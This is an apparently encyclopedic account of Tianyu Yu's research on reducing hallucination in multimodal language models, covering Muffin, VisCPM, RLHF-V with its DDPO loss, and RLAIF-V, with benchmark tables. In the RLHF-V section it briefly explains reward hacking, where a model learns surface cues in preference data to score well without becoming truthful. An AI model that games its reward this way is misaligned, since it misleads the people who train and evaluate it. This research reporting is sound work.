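# Tianyu Yu and the reduction of hallucination in multimodal language models

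## Education and first research, 2017 to 2023

Tianyu Yu (余天予) is a researcher at Tsinghua University in China. He works on multimodal large language models (MLLMs), which take images, and sometimes video or sound, as input. These models often describe things that are not in the picture. Yu is the first author of two training methods that reduce such errors, RLHF-V (2023) and RLAIF-V (2024), and a leading author of MiniCPM-V, a family of open models small enough to run on a phone. Tsinghua University's Multimodal Intelligence Research Group says the MiniCPM series has been downloaded more than 10 million times. The group lists RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and a 2023 project called VisCPM among the research behind MiniCPM-V.

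### How an MLLM works

An MLLM usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, a connector converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers in 2023 mostly used existing encoders and language models, so their designs differed mainly in the connector. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2023) listed seven models of the time in *Reformulating Vision-Language Foundation Models and Datasets Towards Universal Multimodal Assistants*. Six used a Q-Former, a small network that compresses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors. The seventh, LLaVA, used a single linear layer, which is simpler, but doubling the picture's height and width gives the language model four times as many vectors to process.

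Training runs in two stages. In pre-training the model learns from millions of images with captions, while the language model's own weights stay frozen so that the short, plain captions do not damage its command of language. Instruction tuning follows, on examples of requests with good answers, and here developers often let the language model's weights change too. Both stages can share one objective. For a reference answer made of the tokens (words or pieces of words) $x_1, \dots, x_k$, training maximises

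$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(x_i \mid H_v, X_{\text{ins}}, x_{<i})$$

where $H_v$ stands for the image vectors, $X_{\text{ins}}$ for the instruction and $x_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written. In words, the model should find each next token of the reference answer as probable as possible.

This objective has no separate penalty for false statements. A wrong colour and an unusual synonym both count simply as departures from the reference text. A model trained this way can write fluently but include hallucinations, which are statements the image does not support. In an example from Yu and Hu's paper, LLaVA was asked who invented the vehicle in a photograph of a small aeroplane. It credited a team at a university laboratory in Madison, then suggested that the aircraft was on display for visitors, perhaps at an air show. Larger commercial models also hallucinated. According to Tsinghua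 University, 45.9% of answers about images from GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, contained obvious hallucinations.

Learning from preferences is one way to reduce hallucination. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge answers the model has produced, and training makes answers like the better ones more probable. The judgements often come as preference pairs, in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better. The older procedure first trains a reward model to predict what people will prefer, then tunes the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without a reward model. When an AI model does the judging, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

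### Beihang University and the move to Tsinghua

Yu studied software engineering at Beihang University in Beijing from September 2017 to June 2021 and ranked first of 165, according to his English CV. His first paper grew out of an undergraduate project on phrase grounding, which means matching each phrase in a sentence about a photograph to the region it refers to. In these terms, a hallucination is a phrase that matches no region of the photograph.

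Earlier systems modelled context only globally, within the picture or within the sentence. In *Cross-Modal Omni Interaction Modeling for Phrase Grounding*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2020) built a network that relates each image region to its neighbours, then to all other regions, and then relates regions and phrases to one another. A further component matches phrases to regions jointly, since the right region for one phrase often depends on the region for another. Accuracy rose from 71.36% to 77.51% on Flickr30K Entities and from 44.91% to 66.16% on ReferItGame, both standard datasets.

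The Chinese version of Yu's CV names Si Liu, the paper's corresponding author, as his supervisor for this project. It also lists Zhiyuan Liu as his supervisor for another undergraduate project, which ran from July 2020 to March 2021. That project was on pretraining methods for relation extraction, the task of identifying how the people, places and other entities in a long document are connected. Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun lead Tsinghua's natural language processing group, THUNLP. The group dates from the 1970s, according to WantWords' *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, and did some of the earliest work on language processing in China. Yu's connection with the group therefore began about a year before he enrolled at Tsinghua.

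He began a master's course in computer technology at Tsinghua in September 2021 and, according to the Chinese CV, finished in June 2024. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists him at the university's Shenzhen International Graduate School, separately from six other researchers called Tianyu Yu, one of whom is also at Tsinghua. His user name helps to identify his papers, because the code for the phrase-grounding paper is posted under the same name as his Hugging Face profile, which lists his later papers.

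It is less clear who supervised Yu's master's degree, because the CV lists no supervisor for it. The most likely candidate is Hai-Tao Zheng, whom Tsinghua SIGS's *Associate Professor Zheng Haitao Elected IET Fellow and RSA Life Fellow* (2026) describes as an associate professor and doctoral supervisor at the Shenzhen school. Zheng and Yu co-wrote many papers from 2022 on, and one of them gives the same affiliation for both. But shared papers are weak evidence here, because Zheng also worked with THUNLP independently of Yu. For example, the publication list at Tsinghua SIGS (2023) includes *Few-NERD*, a paper by Zheng and Zhiyuan Liu whose first authors do not include Yu.

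Yuan Yao is Yu's most frequent co-author in his work on images. According to Tsinghua University, which lists Yao as an incoming assistant professor, he received his doctorate there in 2023 and became a postdoctoral researcher at the National University of Singapore that September. He was therefore still a doctoral student when he and Yu wrote their first paper together.

### Common sense from pictures

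People rarely write down what everyone knows, for example that a person can hold a bottle, so programs that collect common sense from text miss much of it. In *Visually Grounded Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) found that 83% of 200 relations taken from a collection of annotated images were missing from ConceptNet, a large database of common sense. Their system, CLEVER, learns such relations from photographs.

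For each pair of things, say a person and a bottle, CLEVER receives a "bag" of images that contain both. No one annotates the individual pictures. The label for the whole bag comes from an existing knowledge base, on the assumption that at least some of the images show the relation. The system must therefore work out which images matter. It encodes each image as a vector $v_j$ and, for every candidate relation $r_i$, computes a weighted summary of the bag:

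$$B_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(v_j^\top r_i)$$

Images that fit the relation get more weight. Training then raises the score of the correct relation's summary relative to the summaries for all the wrong ones. An older attention method computed a summary only for the correct relation during training, although it had to compare the summaries for all relations at test time. It scored 17.1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, while CLEVER scored 41.9. The best system that used a text-only language model scored 38.0, and plain averaging over the images with an older image encoder scored 39.0. CLEVER's 2.9-point gain over that baseline depended on both its new attention mechanism and its stronger encoder, which was pretrained on images and text together. Its score fell by 2.0 points with averaging in place of the new attention mechanism, and by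 2.1 points with the older encoder.

CLEVER's scores also agreed fairly well with those of human judges (a rank correlation of 0.78), and its weights show which photographs support a given relation. Chance scenes in the photographs could still mislead it, and it produced, for example, the claim that a clock has a flower. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023. Yu's CVs list him and Yao as equal first authors, but according to the paper's statement of contributions, Yao designed the framework and the experiments and wrote the text, while Yu conducted the experiments.

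### SeqGPT and the industry internships

Yu spent much of his time as a student in company laboratories. The Chinese CV lists Yitu, where he worked on automatic image labelling, then two periods at Tencent, and from February to December 2023 Alibaba's DAMO Academy, where Yong Jiang was his mentor. The Alibaba internship led to SeqGPT, a text-only model, and Yu is one of four equal first authors on the paper.

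Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *SeqGPT*, reduced language understanding tasks to two types: extraction, in which the model finds the passages that answer a query, and classification, in which it picks labels from a list. More complicated tasks, such as relation extraction, are handled by doing one and then the other. The team trained models of several sizes, first on 1.1 million examples that ChatGPT had labelled, with about 817,000 different labels, and then on 110 existing datasets.

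On datasets kept out of training, the smallest SeqGPT, with 560 million parameters, averaged 57.2 and the largest 65.5, against ChatGPT's 38.1. The paper's text mistakenly gives the smallest model's lead as 27.4 points, which is the largest model's lead; the smallest led by 19.1. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which rewards answers in the expected format, because ChatGPT did not always use that format. Training on the ChatGPT-labelled examples raised the smallest model's score by 3.3 points and the largest's by only 0.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger model has already learned such fine-grained knowledge in its original training.

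### Muffin and UniMM-Chat

According to Yu's homepage, his project to build an MLLM ran from February to July 2023. The paper followed in October. Yu and Jinyi Hu led it as equal first authors, and Yao, Zhiyuan Liu, Zheng and Sun were the corresponding authors.

The model, Muffin, does not need a separately trained connector such as a Q-Former, which requires a resource-intensive round of training before it can be attached to a language model. Yu and colleagues noticed that an older kind of model, trained to relate pictures and text but unable to follow instructions, had already learned the alignment that a connector is supposed to provide. They fed the image into the visual channel of one such model, Microsoft's BEiT-3, and put a set of trainable query vectors into its text channel, where words would normally go. As the two channels exchange information layer by layer, the query vectors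 take in information from the image. One linear layer then passes them to the language model, Vicuna-13B. Muffin still went through pre-training on 180 million image-text pairs, but it did not need the extra stage before that.

The second part of the project was a dataset, UniMM-Chat. Several research groups had annotated the same photographs, from a collection called COCO, with captions, simple questions, questions that need outside knowledge, and dialogues. Yu and colleagues merged all the annotations for each photograph and had ChatGPT turn them into a conversation of about ten turns. This produced 117,238 conversations with more than 1.1 million instructions. To test whether merging mattered, they also trained Muffin on the original annotations and on conversations that ChatGPT had written from one dataset at a time. GPT-4 graded the answers on two tests, UniMM-Bench (400 questions on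 reasoning and world knowledge) and the LLaVA test set (90 questions, including requests for long descriptions).

| Training data for Muffin | UniMM-Bench | LLaVA test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original annotations | 72.5 | 36.6 |
| Conversations from one dataset at a time | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| UniMM-Chat, with annotations merged | 72.6 | 78.6 |

The original annotations teach a model to answer test questions, but their answers are too short to teach it to converse. Merging gave the model both abilities.

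With LLaVA's instruction data added, Muffin averaged 75.8 over the two tests, 5.1 points above LLaVA. Most of that lead came from the UniMM-Chat data, without which it shrank to 1.2 points. Even those 1.2 points are hard to credit to the new connector alone, because image resolution also had a large effect. Halving it in pre-training lowered Muffin's UniMM-Bench score by 3.3 points.

ChatGPT wrote the conversations from the annotations alone, but was told to answer as if it were looking at the picture. Any detail it made up would have entered the training data as a correct answer. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues repeatedly forbade unsupported details in the prompt. But their tests gave each answer a single overall grade, so an otherwise good answer with one invented object could still do well. Yu's next project, which became RLHF-V, dealt with such invented details. According to his homepage,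 it began in July 2023, the month the Muffin project ended.

### VisCPM, OpenBMB and ModelBest

Muffin's first use outside its own paper was in Chinese. The largest public set of Chinese image-text pairs held 100 million, but in most of them the text did not match the picture well, and a moderate quality filter left about 20 million. In *Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning across Languages*, Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023) addressed this shortage by training a model to align images with English text. A bilingual language model represents a sentence and its translation by similar vectors, so images aligned with the English vectors also end up close to the Chinese ones.

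The team joined Muffin's image module to CPM-Bee, a Chinese-English language model with 10 billion parameters, and pre-trained the combination on 100 million English pairs. After instruction tuning in English only, the model answered Chinese questions accurately, but mostly in English. The team fixed this by adding machine-translated Chinese conversations to the instruction data. The resulting chat model, VisCPM-Chat, scored 90.9 in Chinese on the LLaVA test set, ahead of the 88.2 scored by Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on large amounts of Chinese image data. In English, VisCPM-Chat scored 81.4, behind LLaVA's 85.6.

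A smaller comparison isolates the effect of the pre-training language. With Chinese instruction data in both cases, English pre-training gave a score of 86.3 and native Chinese pre-training 85.5. The poor quality of the Chinese pairs may explain this slight difference, but the result shows that English images and captions could replace Chinese ones. The method also worked for German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. A sister model, VisCPM-Paint, applied it to generating images from text.

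Yu was the seventh of sixteen authors, and the paper's appendix credits him with work on VisCPM-Chat's training code, training and evaluation. Two of the others came from ModelBest, a Beijing company that now develops the MiniCPM models with Tsinghua researchers, and four came from Zhihu, which runs a large Chinese question-and-answer site. Muffin had a similar mix of authors. Muffin's code appeared under THUNLP's name, while Hu and colleagues released VisCPM through OpenBMB, the open-source community that also publishes MiniCPM. Yu is a member of OpenBMB on Hugging Face. Nine of the sixteen VisCPM authors, including Yu and Yao, also co-wrote the first MiniCPM-V paper in 2024.

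## RLHF-V: learning from human corrections, 2023

RLHF-V (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) trains an MLLM on answers that people have corrected. Annotators read what the model wrote about an image and rewrite only the wrong parts. Training then makes the corrected answer more probable relative to the original. Most earlier RLHF work relied on people's rankings of complete answers, which Yu, Yao and colleagues argued are a poor way to teach a model not to hallucinate.

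### The trouble with rankings

When two long descriptions of a photograph both contain mistakes, annotators often disagree about which is better, so the label is ambiguous. For example, one description might mention a chair that is not there, while the other miscounts the people. Even a clear label applies to the whole description, so the model learns which one is preferred but not which words made the difference.

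Yu and colleagues split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is what people actually prefer, such as truthfulness. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, features that happen to accompany the preferred answers but played no part in the judgement, such as frequent use of certain words. A model that learns $Y_s$ can do well in training without becoming more truthful, a failure known as reward hacking. $Y_n$ is noise, the variation in wording between answers that express the same facts. Noise does not bias the model, but it increases the number of examples the model needs to learn $Y_p$.

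Corrections remove most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. The two answers in a pair differ only where the annotator replaced a false statement, so almost all of the difference is factual. Gunjal and colleagues had already asked people to mark false passages and trained a model to avoid them, but their data did not include corrections, so the model had no example of what to write instead.

LLaVA-RLHF, a rival project from the same months, still used rankings. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), annotators compared two answers and picked the more hallucinated one. The team trained a reward model on these choices and also gave it captions and correct answers, which made it harder for the language model to earn a high reward with a false answer.

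### The corrections

Yu and colleagues collected 1,400 prompts, some from existing instruction data and some written by GPT-4 as requests for image descriptions. They used Muffin, their own model from earlier that year, to answer the prompts, and annotators corrected the answers. Corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes such as colour for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other errors for 6.8%.

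After the paper came out, the team released 1,065 corrections of answers from LLaVA-13B in December 2023 and a larger set of about 5,700 in January 2024, according to the project's GitHub page, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback*. The larger set included answers from several other models and new kinds of image, such as paintings, landmarks and scenes containing text. The licence allows only non-commercial use.

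### From DPO to DDPO

RLHF usually aims for a high reward while keeping the model close to its original state, and a coefficient $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away. DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, rests on a mathematical link between the reward and the model that best achieves this aim:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

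Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original. The first term measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt. For a corrected answer $y_w$ and the original $y_l$, this leaves the DPO loss:

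$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the corrected answer gains probability relative to the original one.

To find the log-probability of an answer, DPO adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, all with the same weight. Yu's variant, dense direct preference optimization (DDPO), gives more weight to the tokens in corrected segments. If $y_u$ stands for the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ for the corrected ones, the score that replaces the log-probability is

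$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

with $N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$. The paper sets $\gamma$ to 5. Take an answer of 60 tokens, 10 of them corrected. In plain DPO the corrected tokens carry 10/60, or one sixth, of the weight. In DDPO, $N$ is 50 + 5 × 10 = 100, and the corrected tokens carry 50/100, or half. Dividing by $N$ also keeps an answer's length from driving its score.

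Plain DPO makes better use of corrections than this arithmetic suggests, though. Every token before the first correction is the same in both answers and follows the same text, so its contributions to the loss cancel out, and only tokens from the first correction onward affect training. This may be one reason the extra weighting made little difference in the tests.

Yu and colleagues took two other steps to reduce hallucination caused by mismatches between images and text in the training data. Captions from the web often describe things that are not in the picture, and instruction data written by ChatGPT can contain invented details. Before applying DDPO, they therefore tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large dataset of questions about photographs with short answers written by people. They also dropped random cropping, a common way to add variety to training images. If a crop removes a dog that the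 caption still mentions, the model learns to describe things that are not in the image.

The DDPO stage took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors.

### Results

*RLHF-V* appeared in June 2024 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference. The conference paper's main evidence comes from three tests of hallucination. One of them, Object HalBench, compares the objects named in a model's detailed descriptions of COCO photographs with the objects labelled in the images. It measures the share of descriptions with at least one invented object and the share of all object mentions that are invented. The test is automatic but covers only common objects.

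MMHal-Bench, from the LLaVA-RLHF project, has 96 questions, most of which need only a short answer. GPT-4 normally grades the answers, but Yu and colleagues used human graders because they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations from the test's incomplete notes on the images. They built their own test, MHumanEval, by combining these 96 questions with 50 prompts from Object HalBench. Annotators mark each hallucinated segment and its type. The figures below are percentages, and lower is better.

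| Model | Object HalBench, answers | Object HalBench, mentions | MHumanEval, objects | MHumanEval, all types | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 50.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 74.7 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.1 | 18.9 | 37.7 | 72.6 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 46.3 | 22.6 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| RLHF-V | 12.2 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 55.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 7.3 | 22.6 | 45.9 | 31.3 |

On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by three quarters. The 34.8% reduction in hallucination rate given in the paper's abstract was measured on MHumanEval and covers only objects (33.6% to 21.9%). Across all types of error, the rate fell by 25.7%, and more than half of the answers still contained a hallucination. LLaVA 1.5, which had no preference training, did as well as RLHF-V on MMHal-Bench.

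The comparison with GPT-4V depends on the kind of answer. RLHF-V matched it on Object HalBench and was well behind on MHumanEval. Since MHumanEval contains all of MMHal-Bench, subtracting the MMHal-Bench results gives rough counts for the other 50 prompts, which are longer, provided the annotators' labels were the same in both. On those 50 prompts, RLHF-V hallucinated in 31 answers and GPT-4V in 37. On the 96 MMHal-Bench questions, the counts were 50 and 30. But GPT-4V also named about twice as many objects per answer, according to the paper's appendix, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

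A model can hallucinate less by describing less. When asked to describe a photograph of a dog watching television in detail, RLHF-V wrote two sentences about the dog, the room and the screen. LLaVA-RLHF wrote much more and added two people who might be watching along with the dog. Yu and colleagues concluded that RLHF-V stayed about as helpful as Muffin, and most of their figures support this. On LLaVA Bench, which GPT-4 grades, RLHF-V scored higher than Muffin in conversation (93.1 versus 89.3) but lower in detailed description (75.3 versus 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 versus 97.7).

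A later comparison also suggests some loss of detail. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, reproduced results on AMBER, a test that also measures what share of the objects in a picture a description mentions. RLHF-V mentioned 46.1% of them and LLaVA 1.5 mentioned 51.9%. The comparison is only rough, because Yu and colleagues did not start from LLaVA 1.5.

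### Which parts of the method mattered

Yu and colleagues repeated the training with parts of the method changed. The table shows the share of MHumanEval answers with each type of hallucination.

| Version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 tuning only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| RLHF-V with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
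| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| RLHF-V with image cropping | 18.5 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 59.6 |

With 146 prompts, these percentages correspond to small numbers of answers. Muffin hallucinated in 109 answers and RLHF-V in 81, an improvement of 28. Tuning on VQAv2 alone, without preference data, achieved half of that improvement, lowering the count to 95. It did not reduce invented objects, however, so the drop in object errors came from the corrections.

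Training on the corrections with plain DPO gave 84 hallucinated answers, three more than with DDPO. Yu and colleagues present this as evidence for DDPO, but so small a gap could easily be chance. The two methods tied on objects, DDPO did better on positions, and plain DPO did better on numbers. The corrected data clearly helped, but the benefit of DDPO's extra weight is uncertain.

The result for cropping is mixed too. Restoring it raised the total to 87 answers and almost doubled the position errors, as expected if cropping breaks the match between picture and text. But object errors fell slightly, when by the same argument they should have risen.

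Other researchers have since tested the weighting on different models and also found modest gains. Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, trained a model that answers questions about videos. Averaged over four tests, plain DPO raised its accuracy by 0.7 points and DDPO by 0.9. Their own method, which compares only the passages that differ and adds a stronger, token-by-token penalty for drifting from the original model, raised it by 2.5 points. The penalty alone gained 1.7 points, and the focus on differing passages alone gained 0.6. They think DDPO, like DPO, protects only weakly against drift.

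Yang and colleagues took the idea of weighting from RLHF-V but applied it to whole sentences. When they removed this weighting and a similar one for errors in reading the image, the share of Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects rose from 13.0% to 17.0% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 16.3% to 18.3% in a 13-billion-parameter model. More recently, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used weighting in text-only models without human marking. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, they had the model compare two answers and took the weights from the words it attended to.

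### Corrections compared with rankings

RLHF-V did better than LLaVA-RLHF on all three hallucination tests, using 1,400 annotated answers where LLaVA-RLHF used 10,000 ranked pairs. But the two systems started from different models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of feedback. Yu and colleagues therefore trained their own model on the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF pairs that concerned hallucination. With 200 corrected answers, the model reached about the same hallucination rate on MHumanEval as it did with those pairs, and the rate kept falling as they added more corrections.

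This is the best evidence that corrections work better than rankings, but the corrections also dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the ranked pairs contained answers from another model. This second difference may matter a good deal. When Yu and colleagues used their corrections on LLaVA, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9%, and the later RLAIF-V paper found that the data transferred poorly to LLaVA 1.5.

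Yang and colleagues argue that even corrections of a model's own answers are hard for DPO to learn from. A person or a stronger model writes the replacement text, and the model in training may give it a very low probability. DPO's updates shrink as the corrected answer becomes more probable relative to the original. Because the loss measures this gain from the starting point, a very improbable answer can gain enough to stop the learning while it is still too improbable for the model ever to write.

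To check this, they measured the probability of 200 heavily revised answers before and after ordinary DPO and found almost no change. They then fine-tuned the model on the revised answers before applying their version of DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this halved the share of Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinations, from 32.7% to 16.3%. But the share was 51.0% before any training on the corrections, so the model had learned a good deal from them even without the additional step, perhaps mostly about what to avoid. Their corrections came from GPT-4V, and human edits might have different effects.

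### Guessing from the scene

When shown a street, MLLMs often report people who aren't there, because streets usually have people in them. Yu and colleagues call this over-generalisation. To measure it, they chose four scenes (living room, kitchen, bathroom and street) and the ten most frequent objects in each. They then compared how often a model hallucinated a scene's objects in pictures of that scene with how often it did so across the whole test.

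In living rooms, LLaVA 1.5's rate rose from 25.2% to 41.8%, GPT-4V's from 8.2% to 19.4% and RLHF-V's from 5.5% to 8.0%. The average increases across the four scenes were 9.2, 5.0 and 1.7 points, respectively. Yu and colleagues concluded that corrections teach a model to distinguish reasonable inference from guessing. In street scenes, though, GPT-4V's rate rose by only 0.4 points and RLHF-V's by 2.3, and both ended at 4.6%.

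RLHF-V hallucinated these objects much less often overall, which leaves less room for an increase. The scene raised the error rates of both RLHF-V and LLaVA 1.5 by a little over 40% relative to their overall rates. By that measure, the scene affected RLHF-V no less than LLaVA 1.5, but less than GPT-4V. The comparison also leaves out Muffin, so it cannot show how much of RLHF-V's result came from the training.

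### OmniLMM-12B and the next step

OmniLMM-12B, which OpenBMB released in February 2024, also used the method. On Object HalBench, 4.5% of its object mentions were hallucinations, compared with 7.5% for RLHF-V and 7.3% for GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to both the stronger base model and the method, but they give no result for the model without the preference training. OmniLMM-12B also outperformed models of similar size on several general tests.

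RLHF-V had eleven authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Yu devised the DDPO algorithm and implemented the training.

The method's main practical limit is that people must check each answer against its image, and the effort grows quickly with scale. More than 50 experts worked for two months on *MM-RLHF*, a later dataset of 120,000 samples. In the conclusion of the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues said they planned to collect preferences from MLLMs instead, once these were accurate enough to judge the answers.

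## RLAIF-V: learning from the feedback of open models, 2024 to 2025

Many developers avoided the cost of human annotators by having GPT-4V judge their models' answers. Using GPT-4V also costs money, and training on its feedback mainly brings a model closer to GPT-4V's level. This approach does not help a team that has no stronger model available. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for ways to get good feedback from open models, whose weights anyone can download, even when these are no stronger than the model being trained.

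They tried this with two models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 learned from the judgements of LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model with 34 billion parameters. The 12-billion-parameter OmniLMM learned from its own judgements, which was the stricter test of the idea. Yao and Zhiyuan Liu were again corresponding authors, and the paper lists Yu's affiliation as Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology.

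### From answers to preference pairs

The model first answers the same prompt several times with only the random seed changed, so the answers are similar in style and differ mainly in content. In RLHF-V, annotators had achieved a similar effect by changing only the false parts of an answer.

A small language model then splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The labeler model, which judges the answers, looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more probable. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims:

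$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}, \qquad n_{\text{rej}} = \text{number of claims in } y \text{ with } p_{\text{no}} > p_{\text{yes}}$$

Suppose a photograph shows a brick tower whose clock reads 11:20, with no vehicles in sight. One answer describes a brick tower, a clock reading around 11:20 and a bus parked below. Another describes the same tower and bus but puts the time at 3:00. For the question about 11:20, the labeler might give "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1. For 3:00 it might give 0.2 and 0.7, and for the bus 0.1 and 0.8. The first answer then has one rejected claim and scores −1, while the second has two and scores −2. The first becomes the preferred answer in the pair, even though it wrongly mentions a bus.

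Any two answers with different scores can form a pair. To save training time, Yu and colleagues kept at most two randomly chosen pairs for each prompt. They also dropped pairs in which the better answer was too short, so that better and worse answers differed in length by less than one word on average.

The model then trains on the pairs with DPO. As it changes, its old answers no longer reflect its current mistakes, so the process runs for four rounds, each with 4,000 prompts and fresh answers from the latest version. For LLaVA 1.5, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took six hours. RLHF-V's main training stage was much shorter, but people had to correct the answers first.

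### Letting the model rank its own answers

DPO also provides a way to score answers. In DPO, the more training raises an answer's probability, the higher its reward. Yu and colleagues had the trained model write many answers to a question and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N.

The ordinary DPO reward adds up the changes in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer, which can favour short answers. For instance, if the average change is −0.10 per token in an answer of 20 tokens and −0.08 in one of 40, the totals are −2.0 and −3.2. The shorter answer wins although its tokens did worse on average. Yu and colleagues therefore divided by the length $T$:

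$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

In a test with 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5 for each prompt, the answers chosen using the undivided score were 7.7 words shorter than average, while those chosen using the divided score were 3.9 words longer.

Choosing among 32 answers lowered the hallucination rate of RLAIF-V 7B on MHumanEval from 44.5% to 39.7%. For RLAIF-V 12B, choosing among 16 lowered it from 35.6% to 29.5%. The drawback is that the model must write all of those answers for every question.

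### Results, and the comparison with GPT-4V

Yu and colleagues went back to grading MMHal-Bench with GPT-4, even though the test's notes on the images are incomplete. They also built a new test, RefoMB, to address that weakness. It has 120 images with three instructions each and covers eight abilities, from reading text to predicting what happens next. GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a description of the image that averages 706 words. GPT-4V drafted these descriptions, and people then added details and corrected errors in at least three rounds. In the grading prompt, the researchers promise GPT-4 a tip of $100,000 for each additional hallucination it finds. Human annotators agreed with 96 of 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on RefoMB and 85 of 100 on MMHal-Bench.

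The table gives the share of answers with hallucinations for Object HalBench and MHumanEval, so lower is better for these two and higher is better for the other scores. RefoMB has two win rates, one for trustworthiness, which depends on the number of hallucinations, and one for the whole answer. MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions on general ability.

| Model | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | RefoMB, trustworthiness | RefoMB, overall | MMStar |
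|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 54.5 | 67.1 | 1.86 | 36.9 | 16.2 | 33.3 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5 | 44.5 | 2.95 | 47.2 | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 19.4 | 52.7 | 3.06 | 44.7 | 18.5 | 39.7 |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 4.5 | 35.6 | 3.15 | 58.1 | 28.3 | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 12.6 | 53.4 | 3.31 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4V | 13.6 | 45.9 | 3.49 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

RLAIF-V 7B hallucinated less than LLaVA-NeXT, the model that had judged its answers. A labeler can apparently catch errors in single claims even if it would make the same errors when writing a whole description. OmniLMM's improvement is more notable because it came without a stronger labeler. RLAIF-V also reports a figure missing from the RLHF-V paper. Before preference training, 10.9% of OmniLMM's object mentions were hallucinations, compared with 4.5% in the released version that used RLHF-V and 2.9% in RLAIF-V 12B.

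The paper's full title includes the phrase "Super GPT-4V Trustworthiness", and RLAIF-V 12B did beat GPT-4V on Object HalBench, MHumanEval, RefoMB's trustworthiness rating and AMBER's yes/no questions. On MHumanEval, it hallucinated in 52 of 146 answers, compared with 67 for GPT-4V. The 7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4V by only two answers on MHumanEval and trailed it on AMBER and RefoMB.

GPT-4V still led on MMStar and on the MMHal-Bench score. It also hallucinated less often than RLAIF-V 12B on MMHal-Bench (28.1% versus 32.3%), although RLAIF-V's rate fell to 26.0% when it could choose among 16 answers. On RefoMB, GPT-4 usually found fewer hallucinations in RLAIF-V 12B's answers but still preferred GPT-4V's overall. The title's claim therefore holds for several hallucination tests but not for general quality. GPT-4V also dates from 2023, and by late 2024 its successor GPT-4o scored 4.0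 on MMHal-Bench, according to *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a paper from the team behind the InternVL models.

### What the improvement depended on

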